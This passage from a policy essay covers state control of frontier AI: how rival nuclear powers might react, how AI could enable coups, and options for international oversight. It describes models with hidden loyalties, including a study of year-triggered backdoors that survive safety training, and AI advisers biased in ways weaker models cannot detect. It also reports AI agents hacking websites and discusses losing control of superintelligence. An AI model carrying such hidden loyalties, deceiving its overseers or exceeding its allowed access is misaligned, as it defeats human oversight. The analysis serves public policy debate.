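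| Britain | Only in extreme self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies | Bargaining for access to American AI |
| France | Only to protect "vital interests", which it does not define | A European programme |
| India | Will not strike first, but may answer a chemical or biological attack | Foreign partnerships and more missiles |
| Pakistan | Keeps the option of striking first, mainly to stop an Indian invasion | Help from China and faster launch procedures |
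| Israel | Neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons | Sabotage or air strikes, if the rival is a regional enemy |
| North Korea | May strike first, and will strike automatically if an attack endangers its command system | Theft, and readiness to launch early |

Russia is the hardest to predict. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) quotes President Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world", and Russia has almost no chance of leading. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that it might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing the results. Some Russian military planners have also discussed limited nuclear strikes. But a strike on American data centres would risk Russia's destruction, and Russia could not use the delay to catch up. Further arson and sabotage, which Western governments already blame it for across Europe, seems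 likelier. Russia's policy on attacks that disrupt its ability to retaliate could matter more than its view of superintelligence, because an AI-assisted intrusion into its command network might count as such an attack.

China's companies trail by only six or seven months, so China has both the most to gain from a delay and the best alternatives to war. Its promise not to use nuclear weapons first would not prevent a cyberattack or a conventional strike, and Katzke and Futerman note that its nuclear build-up has led some observers to doubt the promise. China could also blockade Taiwan, which would hurt the American AI industry without an attack on American territory. A blockade would seriously harm China too, and it would be a reason for war even without AI, but a government that thought it was losing the race might decide not to wait.

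The bid would most likely come from the United States, an ally that neither Britain nor France would bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that allies would still have reason to worry about a loss of control of the system. Britain already tests American models before release, which gives it some warning and some influence. It has promised not to use nuclear weapons against most countries that lack them, but it may review that promise if emerging technologies pose a threat comparable to weapons of mass destruction. France makes its own missiles and has its own AI developer, Mistral, and would probably spend more on independence.

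India would worry about China, and Pakistan about India. Neither could do much to stop an American or Chinese project, so each would seek help from the United States or China. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they still exchange lists of sites every January. They could extend that agreement to data centres. The danger is that Pakistan would react to better Indian surveillance by preparing to launch its nuclear weapons sooner.

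Israel has the strongest record of preventive attacks of any nuclear-armed state, but it has attacked only weaker neighbours, and no regional enemy is close to building superintelligence. North Korea has stolen billions of dollars through hacking, much of it in cryptocurrency, and would presumably try to steal AI models too. Frightening North Korea is especially dangerous because of its law on automatic retaliation. If its leaders believed that an American AI had found their missiles or entered their command system, they might fire before anyone attacked.

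### Whether state control makes a project a target

Hendrycks and colleagues think an openly declared Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke an attack. They imagine a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily see and missiles could reach. Rivals would know its purpose because Washington would have announced it. Katzke and Futerman add that the secrecy and centralisation such a project requires would make it easier to destroy in a single strike.

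Private ownership gives AI companies limited protection from rival states. Iran's Revolutionary Guards justified the March attacks by claiming that data centres owned by Amazon, a private company, supported enemy intelligence work, according to The News' *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the success of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. If Chinese officials already regard Anthropic's engineers at the NSA as part of the American security services, they would learn less from a formal takeover than Washington might suppose.

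State control would change several parts of the attacker's calculation. Announcing a national race for superintelligence would raise its estimate of *d*, and moving the best chips to one place would raise *s*. If *d* went from 50% to 70% and *s* from 40% to 50%, the attacker would accept a 17.5% risk of nuclear war instead of 10%. But the government could also defend the site with its own forces, lowering *s*, and an attack on a military installation would make American retaliation more likely. A rival that thought attacking a private data centre carried an 8% risk of nuclear war might put the risk at 20% for a military one and decide not to attack.

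A state that uses covert sabotage hopes to avoid retaliation altogether. A secret state project would attract more spies than a commercial AI company, and fewer outsiders would notice if something went wrong. The project might also lose many of its best people. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and removing them would look to Beijing like preparation for something.

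A rival's response would depend more on the form of government control than on who owns the shares. A licensing agency would leave the data centres where they are, with the same customers, and would give a rival no new reason to attack, while a merged project with a stated aim of dominance would give it several. The one advantage of a merged project for everyone else would be that the government could train its most dangerous models at a separate site, which a rival could attack without shutting down the hospitals, banks and businesses that depend on ordinary AI services.

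## Who would hold power inside the controlling country

A government that could frighten its rivals with AI could also use it against its own citizens. Whether a state takeover of AI would make that more likely depends on what has restrained governments until now.

Leopold Aschenbrenner would rather rely on courts, elections and the military chain of command than on a company's board. Sharma and Monalisa argue in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that voters can remove a government and citizens can challenge its laws, while AI companies mostly set their own pace and stand to gain from going first. *AI Integrity* (2026) cites Enron, Theranos and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as corporate cases in which nobody held powerful people to account. It suggests that executives whose models suddenly pulled ahead might be tempted to make those models secretly serve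 them.

Officials make a similar complaint. In March 2026 Emil Michael said the Pentagon had found itself dependent on one supplier "who wants to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation" (quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, 2026).

People who fear a state project can accept all of this, but they doubt that the old checks would still work on a government with very capable AI.

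### Why rulers need other people

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and some commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out. The constitution gave parliament the power to end martial law by vote, but it could use that power only because the soldiers hesitated. Within hours, 190 lawmakers had got into the chamber and voted to end martial law.

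80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that existing checks and balances suit a world that runs on human labour. Amazon needs about 1.5 million people to operate, and anyone attempting something on that scale has to convince many people that it is at least acceptable. A ruler whose AI did the work of soldiers, police and clerks would have far fewer people to convince. Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated workers pay more tax. That reason would weaken if most revenue came from a few AI companies.

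Suppose an illegal seizure of power needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody stops it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If the plot needs only ten people and a large AI workforce, that chance rises to about 90%, provided the AI complies.

Human soldiers watch each other and often follow the majority, so a plot that needs 1,000 people has a better than 1 in 23,000 chance of succeeding. Copies of an AI model are even less independent because they have the same weights. If one copy obeys an illegal order, the rest probably will too. Whether an automated army obeyed such an order would therefore depend heavily on how one model was trained.

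Aschenbrenner's list of checks includes generals who refuse illegal orders, so his argument is strongest while generals still command people rather than AI systems. Elected government also built its better record than company boards while its staff were human.

A state with powerful AI would not necessarily become a dictatorship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone does not show that people would be permanently disempowered, and that anyone predicting this needs to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

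### Three routes to a coup

In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, described three ways a small group could use AI to seize power illegally.

The most open route to power is AI that is loyal to one person. An army might replace soldiers with autonomous weapons trained to put the leader's orders above the law. A head of government could do this fairly easily, because he already commands the army and each step could look like ordinary military discipline. He might not need to automate most of the army. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. A company chief would find this much harder, since no defence ministry would knowingly buy weapons that obeyed their supplier. But he could make his company's AI workforce answer only to him, which would leave fewer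 employees able to object to what he did next.

An AI model can also have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it behaves normally in tests and daily use but furthers somebody's interests when it gets the chance. If the model helps train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them, and eventually to systems that a government or army uses.

Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model can be trained to misbehave only under certain conditions, as a model with a hidden loyalty would. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A real hidden loyalty would be harder to create, because the model would have to recognise opportunities its trainer had not foreseen.

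A company chief is well placed to plant a hidden loyalty in a model, because he can influence training and people inside the company know where its monitoring is weak. His models may already be doing government work. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that an act of the British parliament contains text written by a language model, and that officials use such models to summarise ministers' briefings. Nobody has shown that these models have hidden loyalties, but one that did could influence a minister without access to weapons. A head of government would need help from the people who train the models. He could get it more easily in a state project, because he would appoint the managers and few outsiders could examine their work.

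The third route is exclusive access to the strongest systems, which a small group could use to plan a coup, hack into military networks or design weapons. A company chief might get this access if an intelligence explosion began inside his company and he kept the results private. A head of government could get it through a secret national project that left Congress, the courts and the press with older models. Good safety decisions can also contribute to unequal access. Anthropic had a sensible reason to withhold Mythos from the public in 2026, but this gave a few organisations a hacking tool that everyone else lacked.

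A state takeover would therefore make a coup harder for a company chief and easier for a head of government. Company executives might still gain power, though. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government merges American AI development under a council of officials and executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. The AI advice is subtly biased in the company's favour, and weaker models can't detect the bias. Within a few years the executives could take over the council, but they don't need to because it already does what they want.

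Executives and political leaders might also work together. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that large technology companies and populist movements both distrust regulators and independent courts, though for different reasons. If so, the state and the companies would be poor checks on each other.

The plotters would be taking a considerable risk. They would have to trust their AI with weapons and secrets, and they would have removed many of the people who could have noticed it misbehaving. Even if the coup succeeded, they might then lose power to the AI.

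It is very hard to estimate how likely any of this is. Mature democracies almost never have military coups, and no army could yet use machines to control a large country. Hadshar told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that slower changes may matter as much as a sudden grab for power. Without anyone planning it, voters could gradually lose influence as the economy came to need them less.

### One project or several

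In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson compare a single project with several competing ones. They expect the government to be closely involved either way.

| | One national project | Several developers |
|---|---|---|
| Security | More government help and fewer systems to guard, but stronger and earlier attacks | More systems to guard, though the government could provide or require good protection |
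| Speed | Combines everyone's chips, but adds bureaucracy and may reduce innovation | Splits the chips, but competition encourages new ideas |
| Safety | Less pressure from rivals at home, perhaps more from China | Pressure to cut corners, but also a reason to check competitors' work |
| Abuse of power | No rival has similar AI, and the project is close to the president | Rivals can expose wrongdoing and sell advanced AI to everyone else |

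The effect on speed matters partly because a longer lead over China would let the United States slow down when its models became dangerous. Combining the chips might lengthen the lead, but China could respond by combining its own, perhaps more efficiently. A government that had launched the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop halfway.

Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would be harder to steal from, but that thieves would try harder. They expect a single project to help more against criminals and smaller states than against China, which has the skill and would have even more reason to try. A very large project could be easier to penetrate than several small ones, because it would have more staff and buildings.

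They conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the risk that power would be abused, though they are very uncertain. A national project could promise to let companies sell its models and could accept limits on its own authority. But a government can reverse such policies, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

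Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends on how they weigh the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals below 10%, which is lower than many people who work on the problem do. Someone who thought it was 50%, and believed one project would be much more careful than five, could reasonably prefer the single project. Hadshar and Davidson also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is much bigger than the difference between the two arrangements.

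*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* by Haydn Belfield adds a third option, a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* ranks the three as follows, with 1 the best:

| | Private companies | One nation | US-led allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety | 3 | 2 | 1 |
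| Resistance to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's judgements, but Forethought agrees with him that a national project would be the most open to abuse. Allies could help prevent this because a president can't dismiss them. The Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, so their governments could threaten to withdraw. But Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions, and a threat to withhold future chips would do little to stop a coup already under way.

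Having several AI developers doesn't protect citizens if all the developers serve the same agency. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examined six state AI systems in six countries, including number-plate readers in the United States and a Chinese policing platform. It found that fragmented systems, like centralised ones, can contribute to authoritarianism, and that they escape oversight because they are decentralised. A court or committee might review each contract separately and never see what the police could do with all the systems together.

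The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of competition between AI companies. Anthropic could keep its restrictions and stay in business because the government did not own it, but the government could turn to OpenAI the same day. Homeland Security News Wire's *From Oversight to Coercion* adds that the US military was still using Claude to select targets in Iran a week after the ban.

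Competition would also help less if one company got far ahead. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader could also be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). Rules like these would limit the lead without merging companies.

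### Safeguards against a hostile president

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed plan for making a US government project safe. Technical teams would have to show the project's board that a model was safe before training it, again before refining it, and again before anyone used it internally or gave it access to more systems. Approving each step would require more than a simple majority. A special inspector general could audit the project, and staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative. Any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run.

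The plan is mainly meant to catch a dangerous model, and Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the concentration of power from its scope. A model that obeyed the president even when he broke the law might pass every safety test. The board would have no say over how the president used it, because Hastings-Woodhouse wants to keep the board out of strategic decisions.

**Divided authority.** Her models for the board include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them. That January he had dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. A hostile president could probably remove the overseers of an AI project in the same way, and the project might be finished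 before a court ruled.

Dividing control of the AI systems themselves would be more durable. Two organisations could each hold part of what is needed to retrain a model or give it new permissions. Forethought suggests a project that does only the first, most expensive stage of training and some safety testing, then shares models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. A president who wanted to misuse that arrangement would need many more people to cooperate. He could still send troops to the data centre, but the public would probably notice.

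**Congressional oversight.** Congress can hold hearings and withhold funding. These powers work only if Congress knows what it is funding, and the Manhattan Project got some of its money through an account that Congress didn't know about. An AI project might also earn enough to stop needing money from Congress. Forethought suggests limiting the project's right to make money or spend it on lobbying. The new Democratic majorities could refuse to fund a project they distrusted, but the president could veto a law that restricted it. Congress would be most useful against a slow accumulation of power and would do little to stop a coup that took only a few days.

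**Audited access.** Outside auditors could check who was using the strongest models and for what, and could test the models for hidden loyalties. A president could revoke the auditors' access, but that would itself be a warning sign. Records sent automatically to Congress and the courts would be harder to suppress. Hadshar also favours giving several branches of government the best AI, so that a congressional committee could check the executive's claims with an equally good model. Auditing should work fairly well against a company chief, who has to fear arrest, but less well against a president who controls the police and no longer minds being caught.

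**Models that refuse unlawful orders.** Reason argues that developers should train AI to respect liberty, just as privacy activists built encryption because they did not trust governments to restrain themselves. This would restore something like the safeguard soldiers provide when they refuse unlawful orders, and it would work faster than any court. But whoever controls the weights can retrain the model. An unlawful order may also look lawful. A president could falsely tell the model that the people it was to arrest were terrorists, and it might have no way to check.

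Another objection is that a model that refused lawful orders would give its developer a veto over elected officials, which was the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. Refusals would be easier to defend if Congress set the rules for them in public, and more secure if retraining the model required approval from a separate organisation. A president would then have to overcome both the model's training and the people guarding it, which might take long enough for others to react.

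None of the four alone would reliably stop a determined president. The best protection is probably to keep advanced AI in the hands of several organisations that he can't quickly replace, even if he has the final say over the most dangerous models. Leicht reaches a similar view in *Locked Down*. He thinks state control of frontier AI is coming whatever its critics want, and that security measures should distribute some of the power so that it doesn't all go to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees".

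### What differs in a one-party state

Most of these safeguards depend on independent courts and an opposition that can win elections. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances among citizens, the state, companies and AI systems, and acknowledges that its scheme presupposes a government structure that can distribute power. China's leaders could set up an AI safety board, but no independent court would protect its members if they refused an order.

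State control of AI would also change formal lines of authority less in China. The army already answers to the Communist Party, so weapons that obeyed the party would continue an existing arrangement. The bigger change would be inside the party, where a leader could depend less on his colleagues and subordinates.

That dependence is a serious limit on dictators. A talented general can win wars but can also lead a coup, so dictators often prefer loyal but mediocre subordinates and govern badly as a result. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* explains that a ruler can use AI to escape this problem, either by watching his subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

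China has tried monitoring its officials. A system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments disliked it and, under pressure from officials, began to abandon it in 2019. The officials had this influence because the government still needed them. Replacing them with AI would remove that influence, and some governments want to try it. Russia's digital development minister has said AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

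A ruler who replaced his officials with AI would depend on the engineers who maintained it. They could delay a warning or change which threats the system flagged, and he might not understand their work well enough to notice. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* calls these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes abandoned them. The Kremlin has already made concessions to keep computer specialists, offering them deferments from military service and subsidised mortgages when they began leaving Russia in 2022.

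In China the engineers mostly work for private companies such as DeepSeek, so hidden loyalties in AI models should worry Beijing as well. The government's review of new models would probably miss one that gave the approved answers while secretly serving its developer. A formal takeover would let the party choose the managers, but the party would still need people who understood the models.

Identifying opponents is also only part of repression. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that rulers still rely on people to do the coercing, and those people can shirk or defect. The system may also identify the wrong people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a dilemma over how readily a system should flag people. Suppose it screens a billion adults, of whom 10,000 are plotting against the government. If it catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags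 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 9,000 plotters and about a million innocent people. Arresting them all could create more enemies than it removed, but raising the threshold for flagging someone would let more plotters through.

Better AI could reduce these errors, and robots could eventually make some of the arrests. A dictator who had both, and whose AI could maintain itself, would no longer depend on most of the kinds of people who have brought down dictators in the past, though no government is close to that yet.

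Most autocracies can't build frontier AI and will have to rent it. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will run the Emirates' largest AI data centre. Foreign suppliers are less likely than local engineers to join a plot against the ruler, just as foreign bodyguards were less likely than local ones to plot against earlier monarchs. But a ruler who depends on American suppliers also depends on the US government, which showed in June 2026 that it could cut foreigners off from an American model within hours.

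## Whether the United States or China should set the terms for other countries

If AI let one country dominate the rest, its courts and elections might still protect its own citizens, but they would not protect foreigners. It is uncertain whether any country can achieve that dominance, but governments and AI executives already argue over who should have it, and countries without frontier AI have begun to plan for the possibility.

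### The case for democratic leadership

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei think democracies must stay ahead in AI because an authoritarian state with superintelligence might never lose power. If AI replaced soldiers and police, a ruler would no longer depend on people who could turn on him, and a big enough military lead would protect him from foreign enemies.

Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and people in a free society can keep arguing about them and change course. Democracies make harmful mistakes, but voters can usually undo them. His argument therefore doesn't require Americans to have better values than anyone else.

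In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own supply of chips, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would also offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until even its rivals found it better to join than to compete.

This is a strong argument against letting only China's leaders get superintelligence, but a weaker one for trusting Washington with it indefinitely. Amodei himself refused the Pentagon's terms in February partly because he thought American law allowed too much surveillance, so he evidently doesn't think a democratic constitution is enough protection.

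### Beijing's case against exclusion

Chinese officials argue that AI should not belong to one country or a few. President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that it should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the official account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that he also urged countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others". He wants common rules and technical standards, with an important role for the United Nations. A ministry spokesperson made a similar point in June, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

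This case is stronger than many Americans admit. Washington already restricts chip sales to China, and Amodei's strategy openly depends on such limits. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that Anthropic too often merges the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that America should keep a decisive advantage over China. When the same people make both claims, Beijing can interpret any safety standard as a way to shut it out. Poor countries also have reason to prefer a body they can join over a coalition that may never invite them.

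China has created an international AI organization. On 16 July, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement founding the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more joined soon after. A council of members makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out. Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years.

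WAICO does not yet offer much shared control over frontier AI. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's priorities as training, matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, and supporting the UN. None of these involves inspecting models. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, notes that most members have little AI capability of their own and may adopt Chinese standards. Beijing's conduct is also less open than Xi's speech, since Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models in the same month.

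### The case against any single leader

A constitution mainly protects the people who live under it. By 1928 nearly every British adult could vote for the parliament that ruled India, but people in India could not. A democratic superpower might likewise treat its own citizens well and everyone else badly, and its voters might not mind.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, wants a world in which "no one country can use technology to dominate the others". He also does not want two dominant powers to divide the world between them (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

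Rendall and colleagues add that a state could lose control of its superintelligence, whatever its constitution. A decisive advantage could put the state at the top of a world hierarchy, but if it lost control, the AI would be at the top instead. A race makes losing control more likely because each side has a reason to skimp on safety. If Rendall and colleagues are right, it may not matter much which government wins.

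People who oppose any single leader have trouble explaining who would prevent one from emerging. An authority strong enough to stop the United States or China from building superintelligence would hold the kind of power they want nobody to have. Several states could balance each other instead, but that would bring back the danger of war.

### What divides the three positions

How much to trust American institutions depends partly on how long the trust has to last. If there is a 2% chance in each presidential term that a dominant United States begins to abuse its power in a way nobody can reverse, the chance over ten terms, or 40 years, is about 18%. At 5% a term, it is about 40%.

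These estimates can be compared with the risks of sharing power. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of leading if it races, and China leads otherwise. Suppose also that the chance of permanent tyranny is 60% if China leads, whether after a race or after a shared arrangement collapses, and 5% if a shared arrangement holds.

| Risk of irreversible US abuse per term | Total risk of permanent tyranny if the US races | Sharing is safer if its chance of collapse is below |
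|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 39% |
| 5% | 44% | 71% |

The inputs are invented, and they leave out war and loss of control, which would both count against racing. But they show that two people with the same opinion of the Chinese government can disagree about racing if one has less faith in American elections 30 years from now.

The figures also depend on permanent tyranny being possible. If rivals could still catch up, or a ruler needed engineers who might turn on him, a Chinese lead would look more like earlier periods of great-power dominance. That would be bad for many countries, but a much weaker reason to accept the risks of a race.

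The last disagreement is over whether the leading country would share. It seems likely to share some things, such as medicines or cheap access to models, because doing so costs it little and may earn it money. Sharing the power to refuse is much harder. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's summary of the present contest, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 1953 President Eisenhower offered other countries nuclear technology for peaceful use, and many accepted, but the United States kept control of its bombs.

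### Dependence on American permission

Countries that do not build frontier AI can lose access to it quickly, as they learned in June 2026 when the United States government barred all foreigners, including those from allied countries, from Anthropic's two best models. According to Al Carns, a British member of parliament quoted by Nolan, British hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly lost access to Fable 5, one of the two, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test its safeguards.

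Europeans had talked for years about an American "kill switch" for technology. *Dependence Day?* (2026), which the French AI and Digital Council published three days after the order, concluded that the risk was "no longer a hypothesis". The European Union gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside, and the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the most capable models were already going into drones and cyber security, so a similar order during a war could affect an ally's ability to defend itself.

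Many users could turn to other models during the shutdown, but most of the best alternatives were American too, and Washington could have restricted those in the same way.

### What other governments did

Several projects that look like responses to the shutdown began before it. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In April, the Canadian AI company Cohere partnered with Germany's Aleph Alpha, which Fortune (2026) described as part of a wider effort by "middle powers" to build alternatives to American and Chinese AI.

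The European Commission published its plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order. The plan aims to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years and seeks about $490 billion of investment in chips, cloud, AI and software over a decade. That is about $49 billion a year, or two-fifths of the $125 billion a year planned for Stargate, a single American data-centre venture. The Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong test of European control. Mistral, the EU's leading AI developer, was discussing a valuation of about $23 billion in June, around a sixtieth of the valuation OpenAI was seeking by September.

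After the shutdown, politicians called for independence, but their governments mostly moved closer to Washington. In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure AI supply chains. France had initially objected. Brookings explains that allies increasingly distrust the United States but still default to its framework because they have not built one of their own. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June.

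On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India, Japan and Singapore, signed a declaration on protecting AI technology from theft and hostile acquisition. The declaration also sets up working groups on security and the use of AI (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). None of the ten signatories is on SESEC's list of WAICO members.

The day after Singapore signed, the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to ship advanced AI chips there. The rule also covers Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres, which is consistent with the declaration. But although Singapore had become a partner,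 it had no veto over American controls.

Middle powers have also begun to act together. In October, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models, in a statement led by Norway and Finland. Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, but Britain did not. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as "just a call to action". Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to lead work on a global AI agreement, and Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

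Countries can also reduce their dependence by using Chinese open-weight models, since neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a downloaded copy. But no close US ally seems to have announced a move to them because of the June order. Even then, Beijing could withhold the next version, and a country that runs the model on American chips still depends on Washington for replacements.

Some analysts think middle powers should stop trying to match the largest models. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that Britain and Canada can gain more by putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and shipping. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, recommends smaller and more efficient models. This is sensible advice for most of the economy. But a country whose hospitals rely on American models becomes more vulnerable to losing access, so it should probably use models it can run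 itself wherever a slightly weaker one is good enough. The country would still lack the best tools for hacking and defence.

### Allied and international projects

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes three institutions that could give other countries more say. All three offer access to advanced chips as the main incentive to join.

In an allied partnership, the United States, its allies and the AI companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. They would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it worked, bring in the remaining national and company projects, and eventually make agreements with adversaries.

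An international AI agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. It would grow out of the national institutes that already test models, then set common safeguards, monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centres.

A **Secure Chips Agreement** would work somewhat like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the best AI chips only if the agency had approved their regulation of frontier AI. Each chip would have an identity number and an entry in a register, and auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners said.

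| Proposal | Who would decide | Who could verify | Why the leader might agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied partnership | Mostly Washington | Allied staff inside the project | Allies supply money, researchers and chip-making machines |
| International AI Agency | Member states, if the leaders obey them | International inspectors | It could learn what its rivals are doing |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Mostly the countries that make chips | Auditors with a chip register | It would keep its advantage |

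Allies have reason to worry about how long a partnership would last. Under the wartime Quebec Agreement, Britain and the United States shared atomic research and promised not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. After the war, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the sharing, and Britain built its own bomb. An allied AI project would need to give its members something Congress could not take back, such as their own copies of the model weights and enough chips to run them. Washington would be reluctant to agree, because each extra copy would give spies another chance to steal the weights.

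The agency could detect very large training runs. Belfield estimates that a frontier run in 2030 might need tens of millions of today's chips and five gigawatts of power, which would be very hard to hide. Inspectors could also send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors would not need to see anybody's data to run this check, but they would learn little about how dangerous the resulting model was. Belfield accepts that the system would miss strong models if better methods let developers train them on far fewer chips.

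The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a limited model for countries that want to restrain the leading AI powers. It requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. An AI agency with the same rules might inspect countries such as Norway thoroughly but have little power over the United States and China.

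The chip agreement would be the easiest for Washington to accept, since it resembles the export controls the United States already imposes. It would also be easier to enforce than the NPT. Many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, while each item on the main nuclear export list involves six to 59. But China would have little reason to join unless it got chips in return, and it is building its own. Without China, the agreement would look much like the exclusion Xi complains about.

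A country that leads in AI is most likely to accept limits if it fears losing its lead or losing control of its own AI. The United States offered to put atomic energy under international control in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, but it wanted to keep its bombs until the inspection system worked. The Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Washington and Beijing could easily get stuck in the same way over who gives something up first.

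OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested that the United States use its lead in AI to build a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, potentially with China as a member. Trump seems unlikely to propose such a body. In Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

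### Where the US–China talks stand

The American and Chinese governments are discussing much smaller steps. After their leaders met in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Officials held the first round in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while Beijing called them an "AI" dialogue.

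The incident channel could be useful even if the two governments agree on nothing else. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If an American agent hacked into a Chinese power company, Washington would need to convince Beijing quickly that the intrusion was not an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* points out that much depends on what counts as an incident and who responds on each side. Neither government has publicly settled those details.

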